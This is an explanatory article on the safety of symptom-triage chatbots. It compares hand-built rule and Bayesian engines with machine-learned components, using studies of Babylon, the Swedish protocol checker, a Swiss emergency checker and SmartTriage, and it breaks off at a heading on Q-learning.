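# Adding machine learning to knowledge-based medical chatbots: effects on the safety of symptom triage

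## What symptom triage is and how its safety is measured

Symptom triage means deciding, from the symptoms a person reports, how urgently that person needs medical care and where to get it. Nurses have done it by telephone for decades, usually with a written protocol. Websites and chatbots called symptom checkers now do the same job without a nurse, some on a large scale. Rwanda's national service, babyl, delivered nearly 3.9 million triage consultations between 2019 and 2023, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026).

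Many of these programs run on a knowledge base of medical facts, rules and probabilities that people wrote down and checked. Developers can replace part or all of it with a learned model, which is a program fitted to data. This may remove some dangerous errors and add others, which the people responsible may not find in time. The first difficulty is counting dangerous errors, because triage has no agreed set of correct answers.

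### From complaint to advice

Suppose a man of 55 opens a triage chatbot and types that his chest hurts. The program matches this to its entry for chest pain and asks when the pain began, how bad it is, and whether he is short of breath. Some questions are more about his risks than his symptoms. For example, the app MayaMD asks users with chest pain whether they have ever smoked or had a blood clot in the legs, since such a clot can travel to the lungs. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice* (Delshad, Dontaraju and Chengat, 2021) tested MayaMD against doctors.

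A red flag is a symptom or combination of symptoms that calls for urgent care whatever its cause, such as chest pain with shortness of breath. *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016) describes a hand-written symptom checker from the British company Babylon, which usually ends a consultation when it finds a red flag. Otherwise it keeps asking questions. Babylon's designers aimed for ten to twelve questions, or one to two minutes, after which the program chooses an urgency level and shows it to the user as advice.

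The levels form a scale. Babylon's next system, which Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, had six: self-care, pharmacy, a general practitioner (GP) within a week, a GP within six hours, the emergency department and an ambulance. MayaMD has four levels, Sweden's national telephone protocol has five, and the tool in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* has sixteen. A checker with fewer levels has fewer ways to be wrong, so Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, warn that the usual three-level tests inflate measured accuracy.

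The program can do all of this without knowing what is wrong with the man. His pain might come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a strained muscle, and the emergency department could be the right advice in each case, because nobody can tell them apart without an examination and tests. A program can be good at diagnosis (identifying the cause) but poor at triage (choosing the next step), or the reverse. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, found that checkers gave the wrong urgency level in 88 of the 234 cases (38%) where they had listed the correct diagnosis first.

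### Under-triage, over-triage, safe and appropriate advice

Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the person needs, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. Measuring either requires a reference answer. Razzaki and colleagues had an independent senior doctor set the lowest and highest acceptable levels of urgency for each test case. Advice counted as safe if it was at or above the lowest level, and as appropriate if it was between the two.

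Suppose a man has chest pain and no red flag, and the judge would accept any advice from seeing a GP within six hours to going to the emergency department. Sending him to a pharmacy would be under-triage, which is unsafe and inappropriate. Sending him an ambulance would be over-triage, which is inappropriate but safe. By this definition, a program that sends everyone an ambulance is perfectly safe. At least one real product came close to this, as Schmieding and colleagues note that iTriage advised emergency care for every case in a 2015 audit.

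Not all researchers define "safe" this way. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of automated triage with real primary care patients and found four. Three of them reported a rate of safe triage, each using a different definition. In a Finnish study the rate was 97.6%, although the tool had under-triaged 17.2% of users compared with a nurse's assessment. The Finnish researchers called advice unsafe only when the nurse judged a case urgent and the tool rated it non-urgent or suitable for self-care. This happened in 21 of 877 assessments, and they counted the other 130 under-triaged users as safe. If they had required advice at or above the nurse's level, as Ilicki and colleagues do with the Swedish protocol, the rate would have been about 83%.

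### Where the reference answer comes from

To judge triage advice, some researchers rely on one doctor or triage nurse, some on a panel that discusses each case until it agrees, and some on a national protocol. All of these standards are opinions about what someone should have advised given the information available at the time.

A patient's later diagnosis does not always show whether the triage was correct. Ilicki and colleagues mention a patient who reported a headache and later turned out to have neck tendinitis and a heart attack. They suggest that the original triage in such a case was probably correct for the symptoms the patient described. Likewise, a man with a red-flag symptom was right to go to hospital even if he turns out to have a strained muscle. Hospital visits are no better as a measure. In an American study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 53% of the people whom the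 tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours, but that figure alone cannot show whether the advice was wrong or the users ignored it. Correct triage also depends on the health system, as Middleton and colleagues stress, because countries differ in the care they offer between a GP and a hospital.

Competent clinicians therefore often disagree. Delshad and colleagues gave six emergency doctors 26 cases that had already divided an earlier round of assessors, and all six agreed on nine. Discussion reduces such disagreement but does not eliminate it. The researchers produced two sets of reference answers, one from emergency clinicians and one from hospital internists, and the sets differed on 8 of 50 cases. In one of these, a 45-year-old heavy smoker had leg pain. The emergency doctors chose the emergency room, probably with a blocked artery in mind, and the internists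 chose primary care, which does not look careless either.

Milder complaints make agreement harder still. Entezarjou, Edstedt Bonamy and colleagues (2020), in *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care*, had five primary care doctors read the same patient reports and decide who needed an urgent physical examination. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

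κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Between the doctors it averaged 0.20. When a single experienced doctor triaged 50 reports a second time, agreement with that doctor's own earlier answers reached only 0.55, which also bodes ill for any model that takes such answers as its training labels. Two eye specialists in *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* managed 0.22 on a scale with narrow urgency bands. Emergency departments do better, with vital signs to go on and a formal scale. Even there, three senior physicians in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* split on 155 of 657 cases before they discussed them.

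A safety score therefore depends heavily on who marks it. The independent judge rated the advice of Babylon's 2018 system safe in 97% of 100 test cases. Three of the company's own GPs marked the same advice and rated it safe in 90%, 81% and 90% of cases. All four markers gave the system a higher safety score than human doctors who took the same cases, so the comparison varied less between markers than the percentages did. The comparison was less consistent for appropriateness. The judge rated the system and the doctors about equal, at 90.0% and 90.5%, while one GP rated the system almost ten percentage points below the doctors.

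### Why the more accurate tool can be the more dangerous one

Take 1,000 users, of whom 20 need emergency care, and two invented tools that decide only whether to send each person to hospital.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 4 |
| Others sent to hospital | 100 | 30 |
| Right about hospital | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| Safe advice, all users | 99.9% | 99.6% |

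Tool A makes 101 errors and Tool B makes 34, but B misses four emergencies and A misses one. Accuracy counts a missed heart attack and a needless trip to hospital as one error each, and because 980 users do not need the hospital, needless trips make up most of the errors. A program that sent nobody to hospital would be right 98% of the time, more often than either tool. The share of safe advice also barely differs between A and B, because it includes the same 980 people. Sensitivity, the share of true emergencies a tool catches, shows the difference clearly, at 95% for A and 80% for B.

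A's three extra catches come with 70 extra hospital visits, about 23 for each. Ilicki and colleagues point out that such visits crowd emergency departments and can harm other patients by leaving less care for them. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, want a definition of safety that also includes needless alarm. Whether catching one more emergency justifies 23 extra visits is a value judgement, and the design of every triage tool reflects one. Babylon's 2018 system made this judgement explicit by choosing the advice with the lowest total of expected harm to the patient plus a penalty for over-triage. A developer could weaken a penalty like that and turn B into something close to A without adding any medical knowledge. A new version that catches more emergencies may therefore simply be more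 cautious, and both error counts are needed to tell whether it is.

Audits of real symptom checkers suggest that accuracy can hold steady while the share of emergencies caught falls. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers with 45 vignettes, which are short written patient cases. The checkers gave appropriate triage advice in 57% of evaluations: 80% for emergencies, 55% for cases that needed non-emergency care and 33% for cases where self-care was enough. They erred mostly towards caution. Five years later, Schmieding and colleagues tested 22 checkers, eight of them from the original group, with the same vignettes. Median accuracy at telling emergencies from non-emergencies had barely changed, from 78.6% to 80%, but the median share of emergencies caught had fallen from 85.7% to 51.9%. The median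 layperson, without an app, caught 73.3%. Only 15 of the vignettes were emergencies, too few to measure the rate of missed emergencies reliably, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Hand-built or learned, rules or probabilities

*Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* (Naved and Luo, 2024) divides the field into rule-based systems and systems based on machine learning. This common division conflates two separate questions. The first is what form the knowledge takes. For example, "chest pain with shortness of breath means emergency" is a rule, while the chance that a person with a clot in the lung will be short of breath is a probability. The second is whether people wrote the knowledge down or a program derived it from data.

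The core of Babylon's 2018 system was a Bayesian network, a graph that links diseases, symptoms and risk factors and attaches probabilities to the links. A program can learn such probabilities from patient records, but people built nearly all of Babylon's network by hand. Doctors drew the links, and several experts estimated how often each disease produces each symptom. Base rates came from epidemiological data where such data existed.

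Rules can also be learned from data instead of written by hand. Entezarjou and colleagues trained a random forest on doctors' decisions about patient reports. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each a chain of learned rules, that vote on the answer. They also used the same reports to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model that treats each of the patient's answers as independent evidence.

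| | People wrote it | A program fitted it to data |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Babylon's 2016 question graph (Middleton and colleagues) | Random forest (Entezarjou and colleagues) |
| Probabilities | Babylon's 2018 Bayesian network (Razzaki and colleagues) | Naive Bayes classifier (Entezarjou and colleagues) |

Adding machine learning moves a system from the left column towards the right, whichever row it starts in.

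### The safety profile

Comparing a system before and after adding machine learning requires its safety profile, which covers how often dangerous errors occur, whom they affect, how predictable they are, and how easily people can find and fix them. Published evidence on real patients covers little of this. The four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found did not test learned models. They also did not break down errors by age, sex, income or ethnicity, although some had collected the data to do so.

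How predictable and fixable a checker's errors are can matter as much as how often they occur. Ilicki and colleagues had seven doctors enter the same cases into a rule-based Swedish checker. In all seven trials, it rated two of the cases, both children with unusual thirst or urination, one level less urgent than the national protocol did. The checker's designers had deliberately lowered the urgency from a few hours to 24 hours for children without vomiting, confusion, weight loss or certain other warning signs. A doctor who disagrees with that choice knows which children it affects and which rule to change. A learned model might under-triage fewer children overall and still have a worse safety profile if no one could see a pattern in its errors.

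## How a hand-built knowledge base reaches its advice, and how it fails

A hand-built triage engine can match the user's answers against written rules, or it can estimate which diseases might be present and weigh the harm each would do if the user stayed at home. Babylon built an engine of the first kind in 2016 and one of the second kind in 2018, and published enough about both to trace how each handles a case.

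### The 2016 rule graph

The most direct way to write triage rules is as a tree in which every possible sequence of answers ends in its own advice. Such a tree soon becomes unmanageable, because twelve yes-or-no questions give 4,096 sequences. Middleton and colleagues avoided this by using a graph whose separate parts each contribute to the advice, and combining those contributions at the end.

The user picks a body part and answers multiple-choice questions, each with an option such as "none of these". An answer can lead to a follow-up question. It can also add an outcome, such as "hospital" or "manage at home", to a list kept for the session, or change a running score that represents how worried a doctor would be. For advice that depends on a combination of facts, the designers used triggers. A trigger fires only when all its conditions hold, for example two particular answers together,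 or a high score in a user below a certain age. It then adds an outcome to the list or points to the score. An exemption can remove an outcome from the list, so that nobody with a red flag is told to stay at home. When the questions run out, the program shows the most urgent outcome that remains.

The 55-year-old man with chest pain can serve as an example, with invented point values. His pain began after he lifted a heavy box, which adds "manage at home" to the list of possible advice. He gets 2 points because the pain has lasted three days and 2 more for his age. A trigger set at 4 points then adds "see a GP", which becomes his advice because it is the more urgent option. If he had also ticked shortness of breath, a red-flag trigger would have added "hospital" whatever his score.

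The program bases its advice on the most urgent outcome on its list, so an extra outcome can only make the advice more urgent. Under-triage happens when the urgent outcome is missing. It can be missing because nobody wrote the rule, the program never asked the question, the user did not tick the answer, or a badly written exemption removed the outcome.

To build the graph, doctors listed the common or important conditions for each body part and grouped them by the care they need. They then looked for the question that best separated the emergencies from the rest, and repeated this within each group. A decision-tree algorithm does much the same using data instead of doctors' knowledge. Doctors also set the initial points by intuition, and the team adjusted them through repeated testing. Babylon wanted to be able to trace any piece of advice to the reason for it and to the person who had authorised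 it.

Actors then presented 102 vignettes to doctors, nurses and the app. On a three-level scale, the app was right in 88.2% of cases, the doctors in 77.5% and the nurses in 73.5%. (The paper's text gives 75.5% for the doctors, but its results for the three levels add up to 77.5%.) The app sent all 17 emergencies to hospital, along with seven cases that did not need to go. But 17 is a small sample, and a tool that misses one emergency in ten would still catch all 17 about one time in six.

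### The 2018 network of probabilities

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the Bayesian network that replaced the rule graph. The network has three layers, with risk factors at the top, diseases in the middle and symptoms at the bottom. Links run from risk factors to the diseases they make more likely, and from diseases to the symptoms they cause.

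Each link needs a number, and without a shortcut the numbers would get out of hand. A symptom with 20 possible causes needs a separate probability for every combination of those causes, which comes to more than a million. Babylon therefore assumed that each disease produces the symptom independently of the others, an assumption known as noisy-OR. The chance of the symptom is then

P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … ,

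where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each disease present would cause it alone. Suppose a clot in the lung makes a person breathless with probability 0.7 and anaemia does so with probability 0.4. Someone with both is breathless with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. The experts now have 20 numbers to estimate for that symptom.

The network also needs prior probabilities, meaning how likely each disease is before the user reports any symptoms. These vary by age, sex and region, so developers can adapt an engine like this to another country by changing the priors and keeping the links. In Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, Babylon's chief scientist gives the example of vomiting, fever and diarrhoea, which are less likely to mean malaria in London than in Rwanda.

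With the numbers in place, the program applies Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, for one disease, this is

odds after an answer = odds before × (chance of that answer with the disease ÷ chance of it without).

After each answer, the program updates its list of possible diseases, then asks the question that would most help to confirm or rule them out.

### From probabilities to advice

A list of likely diseases does not yet tell anyone where to go. For every possible piece of advice a, Babylon's program calculated

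total cost(a) = Σ P(disease) × harm(disease, a) + penalty(a),

summing over all the diseases in the network, and chose the advice with the lowest total. The harm term covers what would happen to a person who had that disease and followed that advice. The penalty for over-triage depends only on the advice. Babylon did not set all these values by hand. It fitted the costs of clinical outcomes and the penalties to a mixture of simulated and real cases, and its researchers later trained a model to make the whole triage decision.

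A much smaller version has one disease, heart attack, and two kinds of advice, stay at home or go to hospital. Sending home a patient who is having a heart attack counts as 1,000 units of harm, and a needless hospital visit counts as 10. If p is the probability of a heart attack, the expected harm is 1,000p for staying at home and 10(1 − p) for going to hospital. Going to hospital has less expected harm when p is above 10/1,010, or about 1%.

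| Chance of a heart attack | Expected cost of staying home | Expected cost of hospital | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | Hospital |
| 0.8% | 8 | 9.9 | Home |

Two people with identical symptoms can fall in different rows of this table. Suppose their answers are ten times as likely in someone having a heart attack as in someone who isn't. If the first person belongs to a group with a prior of 0.5%, the answers raise the chance of a heart attack to about 5%. If the second belongs to a group with a prior of 0.08%, they raise it to only 0.8%, and the program advises staying at home.

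The system is working as designed here. Among 1,000 people with a 0.8% chance of a heart attack, its advice sends home eight who are having one and spares the other 992 a needless trip. According to the table of harms, this does less total harm than sending everyone to hospital. But the advice depends on the numbers being right. If the true prior for the second group were 0.12%, or if the designers had set the harm of a missed heart attack at 2,000 units, all 1,000 would go to hospital.

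Babylon added red-flag rules that override the calculation, but these rules cover only the combinations of symptoms that someone has thought to write down.

### The 2018 role-play study

In June 2018 Babylon compared this engine with seven human doctors on the 100 vignettes described earlier. GPs played the patients and consulted both the doctors and the chatbot. The independent judge rated 97% of the chatbot's advice safe, compared with an average of 93.1% for the doctors. The two were about equal on appropriateness.

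A lead of four percentage points means little in a study of this size. Three unsafe answers in 100 are compatible with a true safety rate between about 91% and 99%, and the individual doctors ranged from 88.2% to 100%. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, objected that Babylon had run no statistical tests. He also noticed that the doctor who saw the most cases did far worse at diagnosis than the rest. Without that doctor, the human average is higher than the chatbot's score on all three measures of diagnosis. The triage result depends less on that doctor, whose exclusion raises the human average for safety only to 93.7%.

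The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Every vignette described a patient aged 16 or over with a condition already in the network, which had no skin, pregnancy-related or childhood conditions. Razzaki and colleagues kept the test vignettes separate from the ones they had used to build the system, so Coiera went a little too far in likening the study to testing a learned model on its own training data. But the study could not show what happens to a patient whose disease is missing from the network, because it included no such patients.

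Other results suggest that the choice of cases can matter a lot. After Babylon excluded the 2015 audit vignettes that were outside its scope, the chatbot listed the right disease among its top three in 29 of 30. In a different comparison, which MedCity News reported, it did so in 32% of cases, against 82% for GPs and 70.5% for Ada, a symptom checker from Ada Health. Ada Health paid for that comparison, and the vignettes were different, so missing conditions cannot account for the whole drop. But the apps did differ widely in the conditions they could assess.

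Using GPs as patients also made the engine's task easier. Babylon chose them over actors so that they would interpret the vignettes accurately, but a GP knows what a question about breathlessness is meant to find out, and a frightened person at home may not. Coiera adds that whoever entered a case may have contributed some clinical judgement when translating it into terms the program recognised. Baker and colleagues themselves warn against treating the results as a measure of safety in real use.

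### Tests with real cases and real patients

The checker that most Swedish regions now offer online is rule-based. Its makers turned the national telephone protocol, which contains more than 180 guides to particular symptoms, into questions for patients. The protocol works from symptoms alone and suggests no diagnoses. The medical logic is deterministic, so the same answers always produce the same advice. Ilicki and colleagues note that several checkers in other studies use machine learning instead.

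Their own test, published in September 2025, used cases that healthcare providers had reported to the Swedish inspectorate because telephone triage had gone wrong. Seven doctors entered 64 such cases, which gave 390 usable trials. The advice matched the protocol in 91% of trials and was at least as urgent in 94%. This is encouraging, because people had already got these cases wrong. A program does not skip questions out of fatigue, and an earlier Swedish study of malpractice claims, which Ilicki and colleagues cite, found that telephone errors came mainly from nurses who did not follow the protocol or did not listen to the caller.

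The standard favored the checker, though, because the company's own clinicians set the reference answers using the protocol on which they had built it. The test therefore shows how faithfully the checker reproduces the protocol, not whether the protocol is right. The researchers also removed cases with extremely atypical symptoms, on the ground that nobody following the protocol could have prevented them.

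All 25 under-triaged trials came from four cases. Fourteen came from the two children with thirst or frequent urination, whose urgency the designers had lowered on purpose. The other 11 came from two patients who should have been seen immediately. Because of gaps in its content, the checker never asked them a question on which the urgent advice depended.

A larger study, *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, followed 2,543 real patients at a Swiss hospital who entered their own symptoms on a tablet before routine staff treated them. The makers call their product a transparent neural network, a term that usually refers to a learned model, but they describe something closer to a hand-built knowledge base. Its questionnaires and red flags cover 125 complaints and draw on research, guidelines and boards of specialists.

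A first panel of doctors, with one doctor per case, judged 210 patients (8.3%) under-triaged. Two more doctors agreed in 50 of these cases. Five others then considered whether the advice had probably put the patient's life or health at risk. A majority thought it had in four cases, but in no case did all five think so. With 2,543 patients, this puts the rate of such errors below about 0.4%. The first panel also found over-triage in 17.7% of cases.

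This is better evidence than any role play, but it comes from a favourable group. All the patients had already decided to go to hospital, came in the daytime, and could use a tablet. The study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment and those whose complaint was not in the database. If the doctor on the first panel accepted dangerous advice, nobody reviewed the case again. The first author also founded the company that makes the checker.

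### The complaints about Babylon's chatbot

While Babylon was publishing its comparisons with doctors, David Watkins, a cancer specialist in London, was testing the chatbot by himself. He typed in red-flag symptoms and common complaints and posted the results on Twitter under a pseudonym. According to Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*, he first raised concerns in 2017 and asked for a meeting with the company and regulators in May 2018, after he found that the chatbot missed red flags. In one test described by MedCity News, he entered the case of a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, and the chatbot suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis.

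His best-known example, from 2019, compared a man and a woman, both 59-year-old smokers with sudden chest pain and nausea. Undark reports that the chatbot raised possible heart problems for the man and told him to go to the emergency department or call an ambulance, but suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman. Sharkey, in *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*, describes a similar comparison of two 60-year-olds, in which the chatbot told the woman to contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms lasted.

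A lower prior for heart attacks in women would produce this pattern, as in the example of the two groups above, and so would a badly estimated link in the network. Outsiders could not tell which was the cause because Babylon had not published the network's numbers. In either case, a red-flag rule for sudden chest pain with nausea would have given both patients the same urgent advice.

Babylon replied that the checker was not a diagnostic tool and was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario". This is a reasonable defence of a list of likely causes but a poor defence of triage advice, because a table of harms is meant to give unlikely but terrible possibilities their due weight.

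In 2020 Watkins gave up his anonymity, and Babylon published a statement that called him a troll. According to MobiHealthNews' *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*, the statement said he had run 2,400 tests and raised problems with fewer than 100. Babylon accepted 20 of his examples as "genuine errors", which is under 1% of the tests but more than a fifth of the problems he raised. Neither side's numbers give an error rate for ordinary users, because Watkins chose his tests to find faults.

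The UK's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, met Watkins in October 2020 and later wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The letter, quoted in Lintern's *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021), also said that parts of the problem fell outside the MHRA's remit. Babylon answered that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty. In its response to *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021), the MHRA refused to release what other doctors had written to it about the company, because the law barred it from sharing such material.

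The engine was, in principle, easy to inspect, because Babylon's clinicians could see which links and numbers produced a piece of advice. Watkins, who could see only the advice, still found errors that the company had missed or left uncorrected.

### Where hand-built engines fail

**Missing conditions.** A Bayesian network can only attribute symptoms to diseases it contains. If a user has tetanus, which Babylon had left out because it is so rare in the UK, the program divides the probability among other diseases and leaves the harm of tetanus out of its calculation. A red-flag rule may still catch the case because it does not depend on the cause. A symptom-based protocol does not rely on a list of diseases, but it can lack a necessary question, as in the cases of the two Swedish patients.

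Knowledge bases are still far from complete. In *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, Jones and Jones (2022) describe a prototype with 760 diagnoses and 4,000 findings (symptoms, risk factors and test results). They estimate that this is about half of what a competent primary care doctor should be able to recognise.

**Wrong estimates.** An expert can misjudge how often a disease causes a symptom, and a prior can be out of date or wrong for the people who use the program. The program can also err even if every number is right. Simple networks treat symptoms of the same disease as separate evidence, and Jones and Jones point out that overlapping symptoms then count several times and make the program too confident.

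In triage, too much confidence in a harmless explanation is dangerous. Suppose a man's chest pain has a 5% chance of being a heart attack and is otherwise a strained muscle. He says that it hurts when he presses the spot, when he twists and when he lifts his arm. Each answer is three times as likely with a strain as with a heart attack. If the program treats the answers as independent, it divides the odds of a heart attack by 27, which lowers the probability to 0.2%. If all three answers reflect the same sore muscle, it should divide the odds by only about three, which leaves 1.7%. The threshold in the earlier example was 1%, so the program sends him home when it should send him to hospital.

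A hand-built engine can use only the fixed answers it offers, and small differences in how people answer can change the advice. Even the doctors in the Swedish test often entered answers that didn't match the vignette, and the researchers had to discard 58 trials for this reason. One vignette described a woman with pain and swelling in her arm after an operation. A tester also reported sudden weakness in the arm, and the advice rose from care within a few hours to immediate care. A similar mistake that lowered the urgency would be under-triage. The Swiss checker partly addresses this problem. If a user answers "unclear" to five or more questions, it skips precise advice and tells them to see a doctor at once. This doesn't help a user who misunderstands a question and answers it confidently.

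Hand-built knowledge bases are slow to update. Changing a rule or a number may take minutes, but finding the right one and making sure that the change does no damage elsewhere takes much longer. Babylon's doctors and scientists studied the cases that their network handled badly by running each one twice, once with only the facts that the chatbot's questions had drawn out and once with all the facts. If only the first run failed, the problem was probably the chatbot's choice of questions. If both failed, the problem was more likely in the network's links and numbers.

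Figures for the amount of work such upkeep takes are hard to find, but a rough calculation shows the scale. If each of 760 diagnoses had 50 relevant findings, and three doctors each spent five minutes on every estimate, producing the first set of numbers would take 9,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. New diseases, new treatments and changes in local services would then add more work. The Swedish protocol has been in use for almost 20 years, and its editors still revise it constantly.

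Even a well-staffed team can be slow to fix a flaw if it does not accept that something is wrong. Babylon said it could make "quick and effective improvements" to its checker, and in 2019 it changed several parts in response to complaints. Yet Watkins told MedCity News in 2020 that some of the basic flaws he had reported in 2017 were still there.

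## Where machine learning can enter the system

Developers can use a learned model for any of a triage chatbot's tasks and keep what doctors wrote for the rest. The table starts with the option that replaces the least hand-built knowledge.

| Job | What goes in | What the model learns | What people can still inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's words | Free text | Which complaint the text describes | The recognised complaint and every later step |
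| Choosing the next question | Answers so far | Which missing fact would narrow the diagnosis most | The questions and the rules that produce the advice |
| Estimating probabilities | Patient records | How strongly each disease produces each symptom | Every number in the network |
| Ranking diseases | All answers, sometimes medical records | A direct path from answers to diseases | The list, and any rules that turn it into advice |
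| Choosing the urgency level | All answers | The level clinicians would choose | The answers and the final level |
| Replacing everything with an LLM | The whole conversation | All of the above | The text of the conversation |

### Reading the user's words

Babylon's engines and the Swedish checker work with fixed answers. A model can translate ordinary language into those answers without changing the medical knowledge. In *SmartTriage*, Valmianski, Frost and colleagues (2020) describe such a model, which the American health system Kaiser Permanente built for a questionnaire that patients fill in before a visit. The researchers trained a language model on about 907,000 short texts in which patients had explained why they wanted an appointment, each paired with the complaint that clinic staff had then picked from a list. Given a new text, the model suggests one or more of 337 complaints.

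Three reviewers rated the suggestions for 275 texts, and only 20 of their 825 ratings were "not helpful". Ratings were worse for texts longer than 100 characters, possibly because long texts often mention several complaints.

Those long texts could be dangerous in triage. A man might write that his back has ached since the weekend and that his chest now feels tight on the stairs. If the model returns only "back pain", the engine asks sensible questions and gives sensible advice about his back. The red-flag rule for chest pain never fires, even though every rule works as written. SmartTriage shows patients the complaint it has recognised, so they have a chance to notice such a mistake.

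LLMs now handle this kind of conversation in public products. For 28 weeks in 2025, Infermedica's free website Symptomate let users choose between a structured questionnaire and an LLM-based chat. Users completed 116,890 sessions in total, according to *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*.

### Choosing the next question

SmartTriage begins with hand-written questions for each complaint. For 269 of the complaints, a learned model then adds more. The developers trained over 3,000 random forests, one for each combination of complaint, age group and sex, to predict the diagnosis from the symptoms in doctors' notes. During a session, each tree uses the patient's answers to follow its branches until it reaches one that depends on an unknown fact, then votes for the question that would supply that fact. Hand-written rules then correct the result. For example,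 they prevent the program from asking how long an ankle has hurt before it has asked whether the ankle hurts.

Staff can trace each question to the votes and rules behind it, but they are less likely to notice a question that the program never asks. To train the forests, the developers kept only the 50 most common diagnoses in each group and dropped any diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases. A question that matters only because it could reveal a rare emergency will therefore get few votes. If the program never asked it, the patient would be in the same position as the two Swedish patients whose checker left out the crucial question, although here the gap would come from the training data rather than from someone writing the program. SmartTriage reduces this risk by asking the hand-written questions first. In its pilot, every patient also saw a medical professional within 24 hours.

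### Estimating the probabilities

One early knowledge base for internal medicine took about fifteen person-years to build by hand, according to Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*. They tried to learn a network's probabilities from the records of 273,174 visits to a Boston emergency department. Their program searched the records for 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, and ignored negated mentions such as "no fever". It then fitted a noisy-OR model, the same kind that Babylon's doctors filled in by hand, with one extra term:

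P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − l) × f₁ × f₂ … .

Here f₁ is the chance that the first disease fails to cause the symptom in someone who has it, and the product includes only the diseases the patient has. The leak, l, is the chance that the symptom appears without any of them.

For nausea, the model learned a strength (1 − f) of 0.401 for appendicitis and 0.232 for a kidney stone. With an invented leak of 5%, the formula gives:

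| The patient has | Chance of nausea |
|---|---|
| Neither disease | 5% |
| A kidney stone | 1 − 0.95 × 0.768 = 27% |
| Appendicitis | 1 − 0.95 × 0.599 = 43% |
| Both | 1 − 0.95 × 0.599 × 0.768 = 56% |

Learning does this calculation in reverse, estimating f from patient records. If 5% of patients with neither disease have nausea, and 27% of those with only a kidney stone do, then the shares without nausea are 0.95 and 0.73. Solving 0.73 = 0.95 × f gives f ≈ 0.768. Real patients often have several diseases at once, so the program looks for the set of numbers that makes all the records together most probable.

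Fitting all the diseases together also prevents some false links between diseases and symptoms. Two simpler methods, which handled each disease separately, listed bone loss as a likely symptom of diseases such as shingles, because both are common in old age. The noisy-OR model partly avoids this error because a patient's other diseases can account for the symptom.

Doctors then judged the links the model suggested. At a setting where it found 60% of the links they considered real, 85% of its suggestions were correct, including symptoms that the disease only rarely causes. A doctor can review such a list and delete mistakes like watery diarrhoea as a symptom of a detached retina.

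Missing links are harder to spot. The program dropped the bull's-eye rash, a well-known sign of Lyme disease, because clinicians had spelled it in so many ways that the program counted fewer than ten mentions. It dropped 34% of the symptoms on the original list because it found too few mentions of them. A doctor building the network by hand would be unlikely to forget that rash, so this is a new kind of gap, caused by varied spelling rather than medical ignorance.

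### Ranking diseases

A learned model can also replace the network's links and go straight from the answers to a list of diseases. SmartTriage's last component does this for 1,240 diagnoses. Its developers compared neural networks with a logistic regression, which adds up inputs using weights a person can read. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the regression scored 0.258, a network with one hidden layer 0.428 and a network with seven 0.432. The one-layer network was much more accurate than the regression but lacked its readable weights, and adding six more layers raised the score by only 0.004.

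Developers can train such models on cases simulated from an expert knowledge base, as Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues did in *Learning from the experts* (2018), or on real records. The American company K Health used doctors' notes from an Israeli health fund for its first symptom checker, described in *A patient like me* (Koren, Souroujon and colleagues, 2019). Of 1,085 Israeli users who answered a follow-up question, 82.4% said that the app's list of diagnoses agreed with their doctor's diagnosis. These users were a self-selected group, and a small one given that the app had completed more than 200,000 sessions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI system's list in 84.2% of 102,059 virtual visits, although they could see the list when they chose.

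Such figures are a weak measure of triage. In the earlier example, a chance of a heart attack above about 1% justified going to hospital. If a model put the chance at 0.6% in a group where it is really 1.2%, it would send the whole group home, but the error would not affect its score for naming the most common cause. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event occurs. In a hand-built network, a doctor could look for the number responsible and correct it, but a neural network has no single number that represents the link between chest pain and heart attacks.

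### Choosing the urgency level: Babylon's Q-learning study

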